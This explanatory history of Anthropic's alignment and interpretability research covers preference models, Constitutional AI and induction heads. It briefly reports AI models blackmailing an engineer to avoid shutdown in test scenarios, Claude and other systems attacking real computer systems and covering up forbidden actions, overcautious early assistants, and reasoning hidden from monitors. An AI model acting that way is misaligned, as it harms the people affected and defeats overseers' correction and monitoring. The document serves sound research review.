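The gap also gives the probability that a person will prefer the good answer, which is 1 / (1 + e^(r_bad − r_good)). This probability is 50 percent when the scores are equal, 88 percent when the good answer scores 2 higher and 27 percent when it scores 1 lower. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. Training therefore makes large corrections when the model scores the bad answer higher and very small ones when it already scores the good answer much higher.

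How preference models compared with imitation learning depended on the kind of data. They did much better on datasets in which people had ranked answers along a scale, and their lead often grew with model size. One of these datasets contained summaries of Reddit posts that people had judged for quality. In another, HellaSwag, the task is to choose the most plausible of four endings to a short passage, and in a third it is to choose which of two situations is more pleasant for the person in it.

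Other datasets only separated right from wrong, a task the team called binary discrimination. These included Python functions that either passed or failed their tests, and short statements that people had labelled as morally acceptable or not. Preference models and imitation did about equally well on these datasets, probably because when all good examples are equally good, imitating them captures most of the available information. With ranked data, by contrast, imitation discards everything about how the lesser answers compare. Most of what people want from an assistant is a matter of degree, so this result favoured preference models for the company's next step.

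### Practising on the public web

Human comparisons are expensive to collect, so the team looked for free ones. They added a stage called preference model pre-training, in which the model trains on several million comparisons from public websites before it trains on the target task. On Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, users vote on answers. The team scored each answer as log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to a whole number, and added a point if the asker had accepted the answer. An answer with seven upvotes scores 3, or 4 if accepted. The team also used votes on Reddit comments, and Wikipedia passages before and after vandalism.

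This extra stage improved later learning even on tasks that had little to do with the websites, such as judging ethical statements. With only about 500 labelled pairs, larger models that had gone through it were clearly more accurate than those that had not, but the advantage shrank as the number of pairs grew. The amount of labelled data saved depended on the task and the size of the model.

The team also found that training on good-or-bad labels transferred better to the final tasks than training on rankings, even though those tasks often involved ranking. They suspected that a model trained on one website's exact rankings had to unlearn some of them later.

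### Objections

The team wrote both the 14 conversations and the test questions, so a good score partly measured how closely a model matched the team's own view of what is harmless. Their next major alignment paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), showed how much such judgments vary. The researchers mostly let paid online workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The workers and Anthropic's researchers agreed on only about 63 percent of comparisons, when guessing would give 50. At an early stage, about 20 people had produced some 80 percent of the data. A company that deploys an assistant can take responsibility for defining these terms, as the 2021 paper asked, but in practice the model learns the preferences of whoever supplied the examples.

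Readers also disagreed about whether the prompt had changed more than the model's manner. On the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, a post titled *[Linkpost] A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* pointed out that none of the 14 conversations shows the assistant refusing a harmful request, yet larger prompted models did better on the harmlessness questions. The post's author took this as a sign that the models were generalising to other human values and not just copying a format.

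A more modest possibility is that the prompt led the model to imitate considerate people. The web contains a great deal of text by such people, who also tend to refuse to help with crimes, and a larger model can imitate them in more detail. That would still be useful, and it would change more than the model's manner. But under the team's own definition of honesty, imitating an honest expert was not enough.

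The post's author went further and took the results as support for the optimistic hypothesis that stronger AIs form better internal models of human values, and that a little training can connect these models to the AIs' behavior. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo replied that both he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known pessimist about alignment, would have confidently predicted the same results. The author conceded that the results were only "somewhat weak" evidence and said the optimism rested mainly on interpretability.

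Kokotajlo was right about this. A result that optimists and pessimists both expected does not show which side is right, and Askell and colleagues had themselves written that "there is no reason to expect naive alignment-related tasks to be an exception" to the rule that larger models do better. The pessimists mainly fear that a capable system will understand human values but not act on them, and having a model choose the better of two written answers hardly tests that.

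### Human feedback and written principles

In 2022 Anthropic moved on to full training from human feedback, using much of what it had built the year before. When Bai and colleagues began collecting comparisons, the distilled 52-billion-parameter model was the only one available, so the workers had their first conversations with it. The new training also started from this model and worked much as it had for the simulated robot, with a preference model scoring the assistant's replies. The preference models first went through the 2021 pre-training stage.

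The workers clearly preferred the new assistants to the distilled model. The finding about the alignment tax also held for large models under this heavier training. Small models got worse at a wide range of tasks, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when given no examples and performed about the same when given some. Bai and colleagues warned that studying only small models could therefore lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. This supports Anthropic's reason for building large models, but it also casts doubt on whether results from a 52-billion-parameter model apply to much stronger ones.

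Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted so much that a preference model trained on only one of them did much worse than chance at judging the other. Some early assistants answered almost any sensitive remark by recommending therapy. The preference models were also weak on honesty. They chose the right answer in 86 percent of the 2021 comparisons, but scored a false account of the presidential election far above an honest admission of ignorance.

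Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (December 2022) replaced the human labels for harm with a short list of written principles. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a principle, and an AI then judges which of two answers fits the principles better. A preference model learns from those judgments much as it had learned from people's. The researchers wanted fewer evasive refusals and more openness about the rules governing the model. The change also partly answered the question of who decides what is harmless, because although Anthropic still chose the principles, outsiders can read and dispute them more easily than the preferences of 20 online workers.

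### Whether simple interventions generalise

The 2021 paper claimed that modest interventions improved behaviour even on tests they had not targeted. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examined a later case where good behaviour did not extend to new situations. Claude 4 and other companies' models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional scenarios, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Most of Claude 4's HHH training data consisted of ordinary chats without tools. This had been enough for a chatbot, but the training did not carry over to an agent that could read emails and take actions.

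The researchers first tried the obvious remedy, training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining similar temptations, but its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. They then added instructions when generating the examples, such as a reminder to be open and to respect people's final decisions, and removed the instructions before training. The resulting answers discussed the ethics of the situation more fully, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3 percent. This method closely resembles context distillation, but it trains the model on written answers instead of matching probabilities.

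An even less direct method worked better: training the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. With only 3 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), it matched the best result from direct training, a rate of about 1 percent, using one twenty-eighth of the text. The model also did better on a broader automated check of its behaviour, which suggests that it had learned something more general than how to pass the test.

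The 2021 claim therefore holds in a narrower form. A small intervention can still affect behaviour well beyond its own examples, but examples of good behaviour were often not enough without the reasons for it. The question about imitation also remains open. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Even Claude Opus 4.5, a later model with the improved training, answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what it thinks itself.

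## The first interpretability paper: how small transformers work inside

The assistant paper evaluated models only by their answers. Three weeks later, on 22 December 2021, Anthropic published *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. In it, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) tried to reverse-engineer what happens inside transformers, much as a programmer might work back from a compiled program to source code that people can follow.

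The researchers wanted to make large models safer. Users and developers were still discovering new abilities in these models, some of them harmful, years after training. Understanding how the models worked inside might explain such problems and even help researchers predict them in future models. Olah, who had led the Circuits work on image models at OpenAI, led the project. All the founders except Daniela Amodei were among the paper's 25 authors.

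GPT-3 was far too complicated a model to start with. Each of its 96 layers has a set of attention heads, which move information from earlier words to the current one, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a bank of artificial neurons that processes each word separately. The team had made little progress in understanding MLPs, so they studied toy models that had only attention and no more than two layers.

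### The residual stream

For each token (a word or piece of a word), a transformer keeps a vector, a list of numbers that has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. The list starts as a code for the token. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result to it. Elhage and colleagues called this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the total into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities for the next token.

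The stream is a shared channel that does no computing of its own. Layers only add to it, so any later layer can read what the first one wrote. A single head typically works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, a small part of the stream, so two heads can use the stream without disturbing each other. Whatever a head writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative. The team saw hints that some heads and neurons do this to free up space.

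### Where a head looks and what it copies

Engineers usually describe an attention head with four matrices, called query, key, value and output. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that these matter only in two pairs. Multiplying the query and key matrices together gives W_QK, and multiplying the output and value matrices gives W_OV. If x_i is the residual stream at position i, the head works in two steps:

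A_ij = softmax_j(x_iᵀ W_QK x_j)

output_i = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j

In the first step, the head's QK circuit computes a score for each position j up to and including the current position i. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For two positions with scores of 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. These weights determine how much the head draws from each position. In the second step, the OV circuit determines what the head copies from those positions into the stream at position i.

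The two circuits can be studied separately. Researchers can run the model once, record the attention weights A_ij and hold them fixed. The rest of an attention-only model is then multiplication and addition, apart from a rescaling step that the team set aside. Running a transformer this way would be very inefficient, but it gives the same outputs and is much easier to understand. The team said that most of this mathematics was already known, and that their contribution was to use it for reverse-engineering.

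### No layers and one layer

A transformer with no layers uses the embedding matrix W_E to turn a token into a vector, and the unembedding matrix W_U to turn that vector into scores for the next token. The whole model is the product W_U W_E. Its predictions depend only on the current token, so at best it can learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

A model with one layer embeds the tokens, applies attention and unembeds the result. The attention step keeps its input and adds each head's output to it, so the product multiplies out in the way that (1 + a)b becomes b + ab:

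T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E)

T is the whole model, from input tokens to scores for the next token. The sum runs over the heads h, and A^h is the table of attention weights for head h. The left side of the ⊗ sign is an operation across positions, and the right side is an operation on the vector at each position. Id is the identity, which moves no information between positions. The first term is therefore the same word-pair model as before, which the team called the direct path. Each of the other terms describes how one head uses the tokens it reads to change the scores.

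Each head's term amounts to patterns of the form "A … B, so C", which the team called skip-trigrams. B is the current token, A is an earlier one, and C is the token whose score goes up. For example, if "Israel" appeared earlier and the current token is "K", one head raises the score of "nes", the next part of "Knesset", Israel's parliament. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table of effects for a single head has about 2.5 billion entries, so the researchers searched for the largest entries.

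The tables also explain some odd mistakes. A head's attention to an earlier word depends on that word and the current one, and how much it then raises the score of a possible next word depends on the earlier word and that next word. No part of the head depends on the current and next words together. A head that has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also raise the scores of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The team found many such errors. They suspected that the model still benefited overall, but did not measure how much the errors hurt its predictions.

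Most heads in the one-layer model did some kind of copying, meaning they raised the score of a token that had already appeared. The team used eigenvalues to detect this automatically. An eigenvector of a matrix M is a vector v that M only stretches or flips, so that Mv = λv, where the number λ is its eigenvalue. When M is a head's table W_U W_OV W_E, a positive λ means that some group of tokens, such as plural nouns, raises its own scores when the head attends to it.

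Suppose there are only two tokens, and each raises its own score by 2 and the other's by 1. The matrix of these effects has two positive eigenvalues, 3 and 1. A random matrix would have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, but in 10 of the model's 12 heads the eigenvalues were strongly positive. Positive eigenvalues don't prove that a head copies, however. The matrix with rows (4, −3) and (2, −1) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet the second token lowers its own score. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged this weakness and also checked the heads by eye.

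"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" claimed only a limited understanding of one-layer models. It left no mystery about their algorithm, but compared this to understanding a large database, where a person can know exactly how to look things up without being able to hold the contents in mind.

### Two layers and the induction head

Many heads in the second layer simply added more skip-trigrams, but a head in this layer can also use the output of a head in the first. In the small model the team studied, the main use of this was to form induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it.

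The text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" can illustrate how the two heads work, with each word treated as one token. The first, a previous-token head in the first layer, reads the word before each word and records it in the stream. At "sat", the stream then holds both "sat" and the information that "cat" came before it.

The second head, in the second layer, is the induction head. At the final "cat", its QK circuit searches for a position whose preceding word was "cat" and finds "sat". Its OV circuit copies "sat", raising that word's score as the next word. If the model then writes "sat", the same search leads to "on", so the head can repeat the whole phrase.

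One layer is not enough for this. An attention head weights earlier tokens by comparing the current token with each of them, and the representation of "sat" contains no information about "cat" until a head in an earlier layer has copied it there.

Unlike a skip-trigram, the rule does not depend on which words usually go together. The team tested this on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary knowledge of language does not help, and the induction heads still attended to the right positions. The heads also passed the eigenvalue test for both copying in the OV circuit and matching identical tokens in the QK circuit. The team had picked out these heads because they read strongly from the previous-token head, but this did not guarantee that they would pass, since a strong connection could have had negative eigenvalues.

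The researchers later found a software bug that had caused errors in one diagram of how the heads combine. The corrected version shows that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The model was somewhat more complex than they had first written, though the previous-token head was still essential.

### What the toy models left out

MLPs hold about two-thirds of the parameters in a normal transformer, and the paper explained almost nothing about them. Elhage and colleagues thought they could explain well under a third of the parameters, because many attention heads work together with MLPs. In a note added in February 2023, Olah called this the paper's biggest weakness. The team suspected the cause was superposition, in which a network packs more features into its neurons than it has neurons, so a single neuron responds to several unrelated things.

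The models were also tiny, though the team said its framework drew on experiments with large models, where it had seen similar attention heads.

### How alignment researchers received it

The alignment community was enthusiastic about the paper. One reader, who had watched all the lecture videos released with it, thought it was the most exciting progress in interpretability since the Circuits articles. He or she liked that the team had looked for the mechanisms themselves, when other researchers often settled for tools that predict what a model will do. Another reader thought it was easily the best work on language models so far.

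The videos also described a sudden bump in the training curve when induction heads form, a finding the team had not yet written up. This interested people worried about deceptive AI because many of their scenarios involve an abrupt change during training, and this was a real example with a known mechanism.

The same reader didn't see how such a simple device could add up to the complicated things that large models learn from a prompt. The reader also found it hard to believe that, after the bump, large models gained no more from context than small ones, as the team's measurements suggested. Both doubts concerned in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict or do something better without any change to its parameters. The paper had said that induction heads appeared to be a central driver of this ability in language models of all sizes.

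### The test on larger models

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, examined 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In the examples they highlighted, this gain jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed level. A gain of 0.4, measured in natural log probability, means that the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times as much probability as the correct 50th. Induction heads formed in the same short period, but one-layer models developed no induction heads and showed no jump.

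To test whether the two changes happened together because of some other cause, the researchers altered some models so that a head could match on the preceding token without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models then showed the jump, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads after training removed almost all of the gain. Olsson and colleagues did not run this removal test on their largest models, and they described the evidence there as mainly correlational.

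The researchers found induction heads in the 13-billion-parameter model that did more than copy. One matched words across English, French and German. Another worked on lines such as "January bird" and "grey bird", each labelled with a number for its type. It matched "January bird" with "April fish", which is also a month followed by an animal, and gave little attention to "grey bird", even though it shares the word "bird". On a range of such problems, about 65 percent of its attention went to the right places. The researchers suggested that the same search-and-copy mechanism might work on meanings as well as exact tokens, and so account for most in-context learning. A few examples make that plausible but don't show how often it happens.

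### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The most direct challenge came from *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025), which compared induction heads with function-vector heads. Function-vector heads carry a compact summary of the task in the prompt. If researchers extract that summary and insert it into a model that has seen no examples, the model will do the task. Yin and Steinhardt gave 12 models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, ten worked examples of a task and one new case to solve, and then disabled different heads.

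Disabling induction heads lowered accuracy, as earlier studies had found, but some of those heads also scored highly as function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt left these alone, disabling the remaining induction heads in models of over a billion parameters lowered accuracy about as little as disabling heads at random. Disabling function-vector heads still lowered accuracy a lot.

Much of the conflict with the 2022 results comes from how in-context learning is measured. The older measure compares how well a model predicts late tokens and early ones. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in most of the larger models, though the gap narrowed with size. A model can get better at predicting the rest of a document, largely by noticing repetition, without getting better at learning a task from examples. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector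 heads began as induction heads during training, while none changed in the other direction. They speculated that induction heads, which are simpler, help the model learn the more useful function-vector heads.

Training experiments suggest that models can do without much of that help. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), the researchers changed the training to discourage copying, which cut accuracy on a pure copying task by 66 percent. The models still learned to do more abstract tasks from context, without the sudden change usually seen during training. But they got worse at most tasks where the answer has to be taken from the prompt, which is where induction heads should help.

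Other results support the original claim more. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on artificial sequences when all their induction heads were removed. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. The sequences were designed to be learnable only from context, so the result shows more about what the heads can do than about how much ordinary tasks depend on them. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports strong induction heads in all eight small models it covers. But removing the MLP in the same layer did at least as much harm as removing the top head, which suggests that an explanation without MLPs is incomplete.

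The boundary between the two kinds of head may also be less sharp than the experiments that disabled them suggest. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes heads that perform induction over abstract variables instead of particular words. Their outputs can be regarded as function vectors. If that is right, something like the fuzzy induction proposed in 2022 exists in large models, though many of the heads that perform it may not be the ones that copy random tokens.

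The induction heads that Elhage and colleagues found in 2021 exist in many models, where they help with repetition and with predicting later text. The original claim about their importance has held up less well, because they are probably not the main reason a large model can learn a new task from a handful of examples.

### What Anthropic's team now tries to explain

Induction heads are still a standard teaching example, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, uses them as a case study. But complete reverse-engineering is no longer the main goal of some of the people who began this work. Neel Nanda, one of the paper's three core researchers besides Olah, later moved to Google DeepMind. In December 2025, he and seven co-authors announced in the post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team there had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering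 to problems directly relevant to making AGI go well.

Anthropic's team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year it has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside more basic research on how models think and generalise.

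One reason is that a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. The team therefore wants to monitor the network's internal activity for signs of misbehaviour that the model does not put into words. Anthropic describes one method that trains Claude to translate this activity into readable text. The translation may be quicker to use than a circuit diagram, but researchers have to check its accuracy.

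The other reason is that there are now real incidents to investigate. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey's team tries to find out what a model was "thinking" when it did such things, what in the situation led to them, and how training will affect the way later models behave.
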